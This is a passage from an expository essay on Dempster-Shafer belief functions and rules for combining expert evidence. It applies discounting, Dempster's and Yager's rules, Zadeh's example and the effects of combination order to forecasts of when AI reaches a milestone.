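Expert 1's belief and plausibility for E stay at 0.4 and 1 throughout. The pignistic probability can't fall below 0.4, because only the undecided mass moves. Normalised plausibility can fall below 0.4, and with single years it gives E less than half the probability that Expert 1's evidence supports.

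The pignistic probability seems the best of the three for timelines, as long as the forecaster states the division she used. It gives her a number for a bet, but publishing only that number loses the distinction that the masses preserved.

### Discounting a source

Belief functions work especially well when people know more about the source of a claim than about the claim itself. Shafer's standard example is a witness. In Lohn's version, Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation puts a mass of 0.8 on his guilt. The other 0.2 is the chance that her statement is worthless. A worthless accusation isn't evidence of innocence, so that 0.2 goes to the whole frame. The belief in his guilt is therefore 0.8 and the plausibility is 1.

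If the source gives a whole mass function instead of a flat accusation, the same idea is called discounting. The analyst multiplies every mass by the source's reliability r and moves the remaining 1 − r to ignorance. Lohn takes an expert with the triplet (0.2, 0.8, 0) and a reliability of 30%, which gives

(0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3) = (0.06, 0.24, 0.7).

Discounting the expert's estimate turns an exact probability of 0.2 into a range of 0.06 to 0.76. Lohn's formula still gives 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, as if the expert were fully reliable. The pignistic probability rises to 0.41, so distrusting an expert who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely makes it look more likely. This is reasonable if the analyst knows nothing else. If she has her own reasons to think catastrophes are rare, she needs to include them as a separate piece of evidence, because discounting doesn't take them into account.

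Discounting could have helped when Halstead lowered the AI Futures model's 70% probability of the Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. If he had treated the model as 80% reliable, the triplet would have been (0.56, 0.24, 0.2), with a range of 0.56 to 0.76. A reader could then see the 0.2 allowed for the model being wrong, and could recover the model's 70% by dividing 0.56 by 0.8.

A source's reliability is hard to justify. Lohn suggests that judging a source may be easier than judging its claims, as it often is with witnesses. But a court can check a witness's testimony against other facts. AI forecasters have track records only on short-range questions, and an exact reliability of 80% for a forecast about 2060 is as hard to defend as an exact probability.

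Discounting also treats an unreliable source as uninformative, when it may be biased. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than anyone else. If they keep doing so, the right correction is to move their dates earlier, but discounting would only widen their ranges.

### What a belief of 0.4 means

Dempster originally treated the belief and plausibility of a claim as its lowest and highest probabilities across a family of distributions. Each distribution comes from one way of dividing every mass among the outcomes in the set it is assigned to. Shafer dropped this interpretation and treated belief in a claim as a measure of the strength of the arguments for it.

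In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl tried to make Shafer's idea precise by treating belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim. On this reading, Expert 1 sees a 0.4 chance that the evidence proves arrival by 2030, a 0.4 chance that it proves arrival by 2045 but nothing more specific, and a 0.2 chance that it proves nothing.

Pearl then asks why anyone would want this number. An engineer testing a faulty circuit wants the probability that a component is broken, not the probability that it must be broken because there is no other explanation. If she relied on the second number, she could test or replace the wrong parts. A funder planning for AI likewise wants to know how likely the milestone is by 2030, which can be far higher than the probability that her evidence proves it will happen by then.

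He did find cases where it makes sense to ask about provability. For example, the manager of a construction project may want to know how likely shortages are to force a change of design, rather than how likely she is to choose one. In a later email, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), he wrote that interpreting belief as the "probability of necessity" had settled his difficulties with the theory and made clear which applications it suits.

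*Two Views of Belief* (Halpern and Fagin, 1990) traces many of the theory's problems to confusing belief as a generalised probability, where it is a lower bound, with belief as a representation of evidence. It makes sense to update a generalised probability when new facts arrive, and to combine a representation of evidence with other evidence, which Dempster's rule does by multiplying masses. People get strange results when they take numbers they meant as probability bounds and combine them as evidence.

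The two meanings lead to different forecasts even for a single expert. Suppose 2030 ends without the milestone. If Expert 1's masses are bounds on a probability, the expert should update every distribution that fits them, and the range for M becomes 0 to 1.

If the masses represent evidence, each one moves to whatever part of its set is still possible. The 0.4 on {E, M} moves to M, and the 0.2 on the whole frame moves to {M, L, X}. No part of E is still possible, so Dempster's method discards the 0.4 on E and divides the other masses by 0.6, which gives M 0.67 and {M, L, X} 0.33. The range for M is then 0.67 to 1, the same as under the possibility rule.

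Lohn's proposed wording allows two valid kinds of answer, but they answer different questions. An expert could answer "How certain are you?" with a bound on a probability, while "How strong is the evidence?" calls for a weight of evidence. Lohn offers the two questions as alternatives and prefers the second. He also warns that belief and plausibility don't always bound a probability after conflicting sources have been combined. A survey should therefore use one wording throughout and tell the experts how their numbers will be used.

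Wang (1994) makes a further criticism in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, arguing that the theory can't consistently treat probability as a special case of belief and also use Dempster's rule to combine separate bodies of evidence. Wang concludes that the theory has to give up one of its postulates. Halpern and Fagin's distinction suggests why the two might conflict, since the first treats belief as a kind of probability and the second treats it as evidence.

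Philippe Smets avoided the problem in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (1990) with a model that assumes no underlying probabilities. A person's opinion about a claim is one number, the belief, which isn't a bound on a probability. This protects the theory from objections about probability bounds. It also makes Pearl's question harder to answer, because a funder who learns that Expert 1's belief in E is 0.4 can't tell from this how likely E is. In Smets's model, she would convert the masses to pignistic probabilities before acting, and these depend on how the outcomes are divided.

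### Opinions that no mass function can represent

Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, and the belief in an event is its lowest probability in that set. *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data* (2018) notes, citing Halpern and Fagin, that not every credal set corresponds to a belief function. Some have lower probabilities that no mass function can reproduce.

In one of Pearl's examples, each of three outcomes has a probability of at most 1/2. Suppose a forecaster applies these bounds to arrival by 2030, arrival in 2031–2045, and anything later. No single outcome has a positive lower probability, so none gets any mass. Each pair of outcomes has a lower probability of 1/2, because the third outcome has a probability of at most 1/2. Since the single outcomes have no mass, each pair needs its own mass of 1/2. The three pairs therefore need 1.5 in total, but the total mass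 must be 1.

Pearl concedes that people rarely hold opinions of exactly this form. He considers conditional statements a more serious problem because they are so common. Ana, for example, gave arrival by 2045 a probability of 0.9 if present methods can reach the milestone and 0.1 if they can't. Suppose she had no idea which is true. Her statements still have definite consequences:

- The probability is exactly 0.9 that either present methods can reach the milestone and it arrives by 2045, or they can't and it doesn't.
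- The probability of the reverse pairings is exactly 0.1.
- Arrival by 2045 has a probability of at least 0.1, and so does its negation.

None of the four combinations of "can or can't" and "arrives or doesn't" has a positive lower probability, so the four statements need separate masses of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 1.2.

This matters for AI timelines because many forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A forecaster can often replace her opinion with a vaguer one that a mass function can represent. In the example with three outcomes, she could put 1/3 on each pair. Each outcome would then have a range of 0 to 2/3 instead of 0 to 1/2, which is less informative but not misleading. But if the conditional statements are the most valuable part of her forecast, she should publish them as they are and let readers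 work with the credal set.

Pearl concluded that belief functions have serious difficulties representing and updating incomplete knowledge, and that the resulting beliefs can't be a basis for rational decisions. In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, he called for extensive experiments and theoretical work before anyone could apply them safely. But he also thought they offered a rich language for describing evidence, close to the way people summarise what they have observed. Lohn quotes this in the theory's defence, and describing evidence seems to be the right use for belief functions in forecasting. Expert 1's three masses clearly show what the expert's evidence supports and where it runs out, but they are less suitable as a model of everything the expert believes about AI.

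### Outcomes that nobody listed

When 2030 ended without the milestone, Dempster's method discarded the 0.4 that Expert 1 had put on E. Smets (1992), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, instead puts such mass on the empty set, where it supports no outcome. Expert 1 would then have 0.4 on the empty set, 0.4 on M and 0.2 on {M, L, X}. This gives M a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.6, compared with 0.67 and 1 under Dempster's method.

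Smets gives two arguments against redistributing the discarded mass. The first is that plausibility is the most support an event could ever gain, so ruling out a different event shouldn't increase it. M had a plausibility of 0.6 before 2030 ended and should still have 0.6 afterwards. This argument depends on how he defines plausibility, as he admits. The second involves a random device that selects one of two belief functions. A person should reach the same result whether she averages them before or after an update, and this holds only if she doesn't redistribute the mass. This argument is stronger, but a Bayesian would reject it because ordinary conditional probabilities violate the same requirement.

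The 0.4 remains visible, which is useful in practice because it measures how far Expert 1's earlier evidence conflicts with what has happened. Smets thinks a larger value is a reason to look harder at the evidence and perhaps to discount the least reliable part of it, but he gives no threshold. According to a footnote, during a 1980 discussion with Lotfi Zadeh and Ronald Yager he gave up the requirement that the empty set get no mass.

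Smets gives mass on the empty set a second interpretation, as the belief that would have gone to outcomes missing from the frame. People build a frame by listing the outcomes they can think of, and treating that list as complete rules out any they missed. A frame that allows for missing outcomes is called an open frame.

The four periods in the running example don't need an open frame, because E, M and L cover every arrival date up to the end of 2100 and X covers everything else. The milestone's definition could still fail. If it depends on a comparison with human workers in an occupation that no longer exists, nobody could say whether AI had reached it. Open frames are more useful for a list of causes. A forecaster who lists the routes to the milestone as "larger models", "a new training method" and "AI that improves itself" has almost certainly left something out.

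The economist Guido Fioretti goes further in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023), using the mass on the empty set to measure the fear that something will happen which nobody has imagined. He objects to catch-all categories such as "anything else" because they let people set aside clues that don't fit. He also distinguishes this fear, which is doubt that the list of outcomes is complete, from ignorance, which is suspended judgement about the listed outcomes and is represented by mass on the whole frame. Both masses fall to zero by the end of a detective story.

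In Fioretti's account, conflicting evidence makes people question their list of hypotheses, and they start to look for new ones once the conflict passes some threshold. Sherlock Holmes, for example, has a lower threshold than Dr. Watson. Researchers have estimated the threshold only for particular experiments, and Fioretti expects it to depend on factors that nobody has identified yet.

It is sensible to reconsider the list of outcomes when the empty set receives mass, but that mass is a much less convincing measure of how likely an unlisted outcome is. Experts 1 and 2 disagree strongly about a frame that contains every possible date, so their conflict must come from a mistake, bad luck or different evidence. If all the forecasters have overlooked the same possibility, their evidence may agree perfectly, and the mass on the empty set stays at zero.

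## Combining independent experts by multiplying their evidence

Combining the two experts' forecasts is difficult because their ranges for arrival by 2030 don't overlap. Dempster's rule, the original method for combining belief functions, multiplies the two experts' masses. It is suitable only if the masses represent evidence (rather than bounds on a probability) and the experts' evidence is independent.

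### What independence means

Two experts are independent if they rely on separate evidence that could be wrong for different reasons. Interviewing them separately isn't enough, because if both extrapolate from the same measurements of AI progress, a flaw in those measurements would mislead both.

*On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Shenoy, 2023) explains Dempster's precise definition of independence. Each mass function has a hidden question behind it, such as whether a witness is reliable, and two mass functions are independent if the answers to their hidden questions are statistically independent.

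Lohn adds a second witness to his murder case. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If their reliabilities are independent, there are four cases:

- Both are reliable: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
- Only Mrs. Peacock is reliable: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.
- Only Miss Scarlett is reliable: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.
- Neither is reliable: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

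If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Dempster's rule drops that case and divides the probabilities of the other cases by their total, 0.4. The belief in Mustard's guilt is then 0.5, the belief in Plum's is 0.375, and 0.125 supports neither accusation.

The analyst has to judge whether the witnesses are independent before comparing what they say. Once she knows that they contradict each other, learning that Mrs. Peacock is reliable would prove that Miss Scarlett isn't. For forecasters, she can ask whether, before she had seen either forecast, learning that one expert's evidence was worthless would have changed her trust in the other's. If it would, she shouldn't multiply their masses.

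This is hard to apply to AI experts, because nobody can list their hidden questions. Shenoy notes that many belief functions come without a hidden question, and suggests checking instead that no knowledge is counted twice. Assuming independence is also only one way to pair up two experts' masses. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule to other joint assignments, so multiplying the masses requires a substantive assumption about the experts.

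### Dempster's rule

The rule has four steps:

1. Pair each set to which one expert gives mass with each set to which the other does, and multiply the two masses.
2. Assign the product to the outcomes that the two sets have in common.
3. If they have none in common, add the product to the conflict, K.
4. Divide all the other products by 1 − K, so that they sum to 1.

Suppose Experts 1 and 2 are independent. Each cell below shows the outcomes shared by one of Expert 1's sets and one of Expert 2's, and the product of the two sets' masses.

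| | Expert 2: {L}, 0.3 | Expert 2: {M, L}, 0.4 | Expert 2: frame, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: {E}, 0.4 | none, 0.12 | none, 0.16 | {E}, 0.12 |
| Expert 1: {E, M}, 0.4 | none, 0.12 | {M}, 0.16 | {E, M}, 0.12 |
| Expert 1: frame, 0.2 | {L}, 0.06 | {M, L}, 0.08 | frame, 0.06 |

The three cells with no shared outcome give K = 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.40. Dividing the other six by 0.60 gives the combined masses:

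| Set | Combined mass |
|---|---|
| {E} | 0.20 |
| {M} | 0.267 |
| {L} | 0.10 |
| {E, M} | 0.20 |
| {M, L} | 0.133 |
| Frame | 0.10 |

The combined belief in E is 0.20, and its plausibility is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50. The combined belief is lower than Expert 1's own belief of 0.4, which makes sense if the 0.4 is a weight of evidence, because contrary evidence can reduce it. It would make no sense if the 0.4 were a lower bound on a probability, since Expert 1 would already have ruled out anything below it.

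M now has a mass of 0.267, although neither expert gave any mass to M alone. Part of Expert 1's evidence supports arrival by 2045, and part of Expert 2's supports arrival between 2031 and 2100. If both parts are sound, the milestone has to arrive in 2031–2045. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on both experts being right, so someone who thinks one of them is mistaken has much less reason to expect M.

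### Where the conflict goes

The 0.40 of conflict is the weight on pairs of statements that can't both be true. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the remaining weights. Ronald Yager's rule instead adds it to the whole frame, treating the contradiction as ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule assumes that at least one statement in each contradictory pair is true. The product of 0.12 from Expert 1's {E} and Expert 2's {L} therefore goes to {E, L}. The other two conflicting products, 0.16 and 0.12, go to {E, M, L}.

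| Event | Dempster | Yager | Dubois–Prade |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (by end of 2030) | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.70 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| M (2031–2045) | 0.27 to 0.70 | 0.16 to 0.82 | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| L (2046–2100) | 0.10 to 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.60 | 0.06 to 0.60 |
| X (after 2100 or never) | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.46 | 0 to 0.06 |
| E or M (by end of 2045) | 0.67 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.94 |

Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule give the same range for E but differ greatly on X. The experts' upper values for X were 0.2 and 0.3, but Yager's rule gives a combined upper value of 0.46. This is because it assigns the conflicting mass to the whole frame, which includes X, even though the experts were disagreeing about which of the earlier periods was right. Dubois and Prade's rule avoids this, so it is the better of the two for this example.

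Lohn thinks Yager's rule may suit conflicts that come from the experts' partial ignorance, but he shows that the choice between it and Dempster's rule hardly matters when there is little conflict. In his example, two experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.15 and 0.2, and an analyst treats each as 30% reliable. Their triplets become (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). K is only 0.026, and the combined range for a catastrophe is 0.078 to 0.58 under Dempster's rule and 0.076 to 0.59 under Yager's.

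Dempster's rule has the stronger theoretical support. In *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, Wilson (2013) proves that two fairly simple assumptions determine the rule uniquely, and makes explicit the independence it needs. In *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, Pichon and Denœux (2010) give a new justification for the version Smets preferred, which skips the fourth step and leaves K on the empty set. They derive it from the principle of least commitment, which is to claim no more than the evidence requires. An analyst can learn from these results what she has to assume, but she still has to decide whether those assumptions hold for her experts. With K at 0.40, the narrow range of 0.20 to 0.50 for E depends heavily on that decision.

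### Minimum and product

Possibility theory offers simpler ways to combine the experts. For each period, the analyst can take either the smaller of the two possibilities or their product.

| Period | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Minimum | Product | Dempster's plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| L | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
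| X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The highest minimum, called the height, is 0.6. No period is fully possible for both experts, and the shortfall of 0.4 from 1 measures how far they contradict each other. This shortfall equals K here only by coincidence. Dividing each column by its largest number restores a proper possibility distribution. E then has a range of 0 to 0.5 under the minimum and 0 to 0.71 under the product, while M becomes fully possible under both.

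The minimum keeps only the stronger objection to each period, whereas the product counts both. For X, possibilities of 0.2 and 0.3 give a minimum of 0.2 but a product of 0.06. The product is reasonable if the experts have separate reasons to doubt X. If they may be repeating the same reason, the minimum is safer, because using it to combine an opinion with itself leaves the opinion unchanged. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, explain that analysts usually require this property when they don't know how sources depend on each other.

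The product column is 0.6 times the column of Dempster's plausibilities. The plausibility of E is the total mass on sets that contain E, and the intersection of two sets contains E only if both sets do. The products of masses on intersections containing E therefore add up to the product of the experts' plausibilities, 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Dempster's rule then divides by 1 − K = 0.6, which gives 0.5. So multiplying four pairs of numbers is enough to find the most plausible period.

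This shortcut works only for single periods. The experts' plausibilities for "E or M" are 1 and 0.7, and dividing their product by 0.6 would give 1.17, whereas the correct plausibility is 0.90. The product is too large because it includes pairs of sets that each contain E or M but have neither in common. A possibility distribution also can't represent the full result of Dempster's rule, because it requires the sets with mass to be nested, and {E}, {M} and {L} all have mass but aren't nested.

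### How agreement adds up

Multiplication has its largest effect when experts agree. Lohn considers two experts with beliefs of 0.15 and 0.2 in a catastrophe and no evidence against it, so that the rest of their mass is ignorance. The combined mass stays uncommitted only if both experts' evidence fails, so the combined belief is

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

The same calculation applies to a forecast of arrival by 2030. If ten independent experts each had a belief of 0.15, their combined belief would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80, even though none of them came close to thinking the evidence settled the matter.

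Combining ten experts' beliefs of 0.15 into a belief of 0.80 is correct if the experts have ten independent arguments, each with a 15% chance of proving the claim, because 0.80 is then the chance that at least one argument succeeds. But ten AI experts are unlikely to have ten independent arguments, and if they all rely on the same one, the combined belief should stay at 0.15.

Combining independent experts also reduces ignorance quickly when each has evidence on both sides. Suppose each of ten experts puts 0.15 on arrival by 2045, 0.15 on later or never, and 0.7 on ignorance. Each expert's range for arrival by 2045 is then 0.15 to 0.85. Dempster's rule combines these into a range of 0.46 to 0.54, which is almost an exact probability of one half. The result appears to rest on extensive evidence, although each expert admitted to knowing little. The rule reaches this precision by discarding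 a conflict of 0.63. If the analyst instead multiplies all ten sets of masses and then moves the conflict to ignorance, as Yager would, the range is 0.17 to 0.83, which is much closer to what a reader would expect from ten such experts.

*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) objects to reinforcement more generally. It considers a coin that two sources describe as biased, and shows that Dempster's rule gives a stronger bias than either source reported. For example, if both sources give heads 0.9 and tails 0.1, the rule gives heads 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99. The paper concludes that the rule treats the sources as if they described two independent phenomena, when they describe the same one, and rejects the rule altogether.

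The objection is right when the 0.9 describes chance, but not when it reflects lack of knowledge. If both sources have found that the coin lands heads 90% of the time in the long run, their agreement confirms the 0.9 and gives no reason to raise it. But suppose the coin has already landed, and each source has caught a separate glimpse that makes heads nine times as likely as tails. If heads and tails were equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads is now 0.99.

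Two experts' judgments should reinforce each other when they have separate evidence about whether present methods can reach the milestone, but not when each estimates a 15% chance that an earthquake will disrupt the supply of chips. A forecast of an arrival date usually mixes chance with lack of knowledge, and Dempster's rule can't separate them afterwards.

### The hidden prior

The results change completely if Lohn's two experts mean 0.15 and 0.2 as ordinary probabilities, with 0.85 and 0.8 against a catastrophe and no ignorance. They agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. K is 0.29, and Dempster's rule gives

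0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68) = 0.042.

Lohn explains that if both experts independently provide evidence against a catastrophe, their combined probability should be low, and notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same number. But this is true only if each expert started from 50% and the evidence lowered it. If both started from 10% and their evidence raised it to 15% and 20%, the combined probability should be higher than either.

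The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its negation. Both experts' odds already include the starting odds, so multiplying them counts the starting odds twice. The analyst has to divide by them once:

(0.15/0.85) × (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 0.40.

Odds of 0.40 are a probability of 0.28, nearly seven times 0.042. The table shows how the answer varies with the shared starting point.

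| Probability before either expert's evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
| 2% | 0.68 |

In the second row, the expert who says 20% has learned nothing, so the answer is the other expert's 15%.

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han argue that Dempster's rule therefore doesn't generalise Bayes' theorem, because the two disagree whenever the prior probability is informative. But they agree if the analyst counts the prior only once. The first expert's evidence is 1.59 times as probable with a catastrophe as without one, and the second's is 2.25 times as probable. The analyst can represent these ratios as masses of 0.37 and 0.56 on a catastrophe, leaving the rest uncommitted. If she adds the 10% prior as a third source, with a mass of 0.1 on a catastrophe and 0.9 on no catastrophe, Dempster's rule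 also gives 0.28.

The rule can handle a prior, but survey respondents who give a 15% probability of arrival by 2030 rarely say what probability they would have given without their own evidence. Someone who started with a low estimate like Davidson's and someone who started at 50% may both answer 15%, the first because the evidence raised their estimate and the second because it lowered theirs. An analyst who multiplies published probabilities therefore has to ask forecasters for their starting points or assume them.

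With more than two outcomes, the hidden prior gives each an equal probability, so this way of combining experts also suffers from partition dependence. Suppose two experts both give E 0.4. If they put the other 0.6 on "not E" as a whole, Dempster's rule gives E 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. If they instead put 0.2 on each of M, L and X, the result is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12) = 0.57. The hidden prior for E is 0.5 in the first case, which makes 0.4 evidence against E, but 0.25 in the second, which makes 0.4 evidence for it.

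Assigning mass to larger sets helps here. If the second pair of experts had no evidence for dividing the 0.6 equally, they should have left it on {M, L, X}. The answer would then have stayed at 0.31 however finely anyone divided the later years.

### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known criticism of Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and a 0.01 probability of a brain tumour. Another doctor gives a 0.99 probability of concussion and a 0.01 probability of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule combines these opinions into a probability of 1 that the patient has a brain tumour.

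In timeline terms, suppose one forecaster, Carla, puts 0.99 on E and 0.01 on M, while another, Dan, puts 0.99 on L and 0.01 on M. M is the only period that both allow. K is 0.9999, the remaining 0.0001 is all on M, and dividing by 0.0001 makes M certain, even though both forecasters thought it very unlikely. M would also be certain if they had used 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.99 and 0.01. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this insensitivity to the inputs as even harder to accept than the result itself.

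Yager's rule gives M 0.0001 and the frame 0.9999, which represents almost complete ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.9801 on {E, L}, which leaves M with a range of 0.0001 to 0.02. This seems the most sensible answer, because it implies that one forecaster is probably right but not which one.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Carla gave L a probability of exactly zero, so no evidence could persuade her of it, and Dan did the same for E. If both are right to rule these out, M is certain because it is the only option left. A Bayesian who multiplied the two distributions would get the same result, so the problem isn't peculiar to belief functions.

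This defence is easy to test by changing the inputs slightly. In the table, each forecaster first moves a little probability from their favourite period to the other's favourite. The last two rows keep the original numbers but discount both forecasters.

| Change | Belief in E | Belief in M | Belief in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 for the other's favourite | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
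| 0.01 for the other's favourite | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Both forecasters 99% reliable | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.49 |
| Both forecasters 90% reliable | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Either change removes the absurd result, so the defenders are right that the zeros caused it. But the same table also supports the critics, because the belief in M depends on whether each forecaster said 0, 0.0001 or 0.01, and nobody can estimate the date of an unprecedented event well enough to choose between these values.

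*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that discounting can improve the inputs but denies that it fixes the rule when the conflict stays high. In this example the criticism is only partly right. With both forecasters 99% reliable, K is still 0.98, yet the result no longer favours M. But if Carla is 99% reliable and Dan is 90% reliable, the belief in E rises from 0.49 to 0.90. This happens because Carla is ten times less likely to be unreliable, and under such strong conflict the result depends almost entirely on this ratio. Nobody can measure reliability that exactly, so the result would be almost arbitrary.

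Some defenders recommend rejecting the rule's answer when K is too high. According to the same paper, though, any threshold is arbitrary, since a cutoff of 0.7 would keep a result at 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001. K is also a poor measure of disagreement. If two forecasters both give 0.25 to each of the four periods, they agree completely, but K is 0.75. Experts 1 and 2 contradict each other about the next two decades, yet their K is only 0.40. A high K is a good reason to check which statements produced it, but it can't show by itself that anything is wrong.

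Another defence, which Haenni published in 2005, changes the model of the situation. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through a version in which the first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, so each chose between a different pair of diseases. The model then assumes that the patient has the disease diagnosed by one doctor or the other. This gives meningitis and concussion a plausibility of 0.99 each, and the tumour 0.02.

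*DSmT* objects that this solves a modified example and leaves the insensitivity to the numbers unexplained. The objection is fair, because the original rule assumes that both sources are sound, while the new model assumes only that at least one is. For Zadeh's doctors, the new model gives the same masses as Dubois and Prade's rule, but it would be a poor general replacement for the original rule. With Experts 1 and 2, it would assign each product to all the outcomes in either set, widening the range for E to 0 to 1. This would discard Expert 1's evidence for early arrival, Expert 2's evidence against it, and the part on which they agree.

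Critics have also tried to settle the question with a physical experiment. For a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1, Dezert and colleagues designed a circuit with three lights, one for each disease, and two branches, one for each doctor. The first branch alone sends about 32.5 milliamps through the first light, none through the second and 3.6 through the third. The second branch alone swaps the currents through the first two lights. In a simulation with both branches on, the lights' shares were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dempster's rule would give the third light a share of 1, so they conclude that the experiment invalidates the rule for this case.

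However, the experiment doesn't test the rule. Currents in the two branches add, so the circuit averages the two sets of numbers by design. It would be a good model of two sources that each supply half of some total, but not of two witnesses to a single fact. If one witness's statement rules out a suspect, that suspect's number should fall to zero, and averaging would only lower it.

Another counterexample from Dezert and colleagues does not depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts 0.4 on E and 0.6 on {E, M}, while a second puts 0.8 on L, 0.1 on {E, M} and 0.1 on the frame. Dempster's rule returns the first forecaster's masses unchanged. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* calls this dictatorial power. The cause is again a claim of certainty, since the first forecaster put no mass on any set that includes L. If the first forecaster is treated as 90% reliable,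 the combined belief in L rises from 0 to 0.29.

Zadeh's critics and sympathisers have proposed many replacements for Dempster's rule. One of them, proportional conflict redistribution, returns each conflicting product to the two statements that produced it, in proportion to their masses. In the 0.9 and 0.1 version of Zadeh's example, it gives the two main diagnoses 0.486 each and the tumour 0.028. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024) uses a new procedure based on probabilistic logic to remove the same paradox.

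For AI timelines, Zadeh's example mainly shows what to ask the experts. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule should ensure that every expert leaves some mass on the whole frame, as Experts 1 and 2 did with 0.2 and 0.3. This prevents a period from receiving the most belief only because no expert remembered to exclude it. It doesn't remove the false precision that comes from discarding a large conflict, so Dubois and Prade's rule is safer when two experts contradict each other as sharply as Carla and Dan.

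### The order of the experts

A rule is associative if the result is the same whichever experts the analyst combines first. Dempster's rule is associative, with or without the final division, and so is multiplying possibilities, but Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule are not.

Expert 3 puts 0.5 on E and 0.5 on the whole frame. The table shows how adding this expert affects the combined belief in E.

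| Order | Dempster | Yager | Dubois–Prade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, then 3 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 3, then 2 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 and 3, then 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Under Yager's rule, the belief in E nearly doubles if Expert 3 comes last instead of Expert 2. Combining Experts 1 and 2 first turns their conflict into ignorance, which doesn't conflict with Expert 3's evidence. If Expert 2 comes last, the evidence against E conflicts with the combined evidence for it from the other two experts, and more of that evidence ends up as conflict. The order in which experts answer a survey shouldn't affect the forecast this much.

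Taking the minimum is associative, but if the analyst rescales after each step, the result can depend on the order in which she combines the experts. If she combines Experts 1 and 2, rescales so that the highest possibility is 1, then adds Expert 3 and rescales again, E has a possibility of 1. If she starts with Experts 1 and 3 and adds Expert 2 last, E has a possibility of 0.6.

The remedy in each case is to combine all the experts in one step and deal with the conflict only at the end. For three experts, the analyst multiplies one mass from each, finds the outcomes that all three sets share, and moves the conflict once. Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule then both give E a belief of 0.21. With the minimum, she takes the smallest of the three possibilities for each period and rescales once, which gives E a possibility of 0.6.

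If a fourth expert answers a year later, a forecaster who used Dempster's rule can update her forecast by combining the new answer with the masses she has already combined. With the other rules, she has to start again from every expert's original masses, so she has to keep them.

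## Combining experts who share evidence or contradict each other

AI forecasters rarely have the independent evidence that Dempster's rule requires. Lifland and colleagues, for example, drew on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, so their evidence isn't independent of METR's. Forecasters also see each other's views. Ord chose a broad distribution largely because other forecasters disagree, and Metaculus users can see the combined forecast before they enter their own.

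Experts who share evidence may still disagree about it. Lohn imagines two who read the same articles about AI risk and come to different conclusions. Multiplying their masses counts the articles twice, so an analyst needs a rule that avoids this and still gives a sensible answer when experts contradict each other.

### Counting one expert several times

Suppose an analyst thinks she has several independent experts, but they have all copied Expert 1. Each copy puts 0.4 on E and 0.6 on other sets, so Dempster's rule gives E a belief of 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n copies. That is 0.64 with two copies and 0.92 with five, although the copies add no new evidence. The conflict K stays at 0 because the copies never contradict each other, so she can't use it to detect the copying.

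The copies also outweigh Expert 2. Experts 1 and 2 together gave E a range of 0.20 to 0.50. With five copies of Expert 1 and one of Expert 2, the range is 0.84 to 0.91.

Under the minimum rule, Expert 1's range for E stays at 0.4 to 1 however many copies there are.

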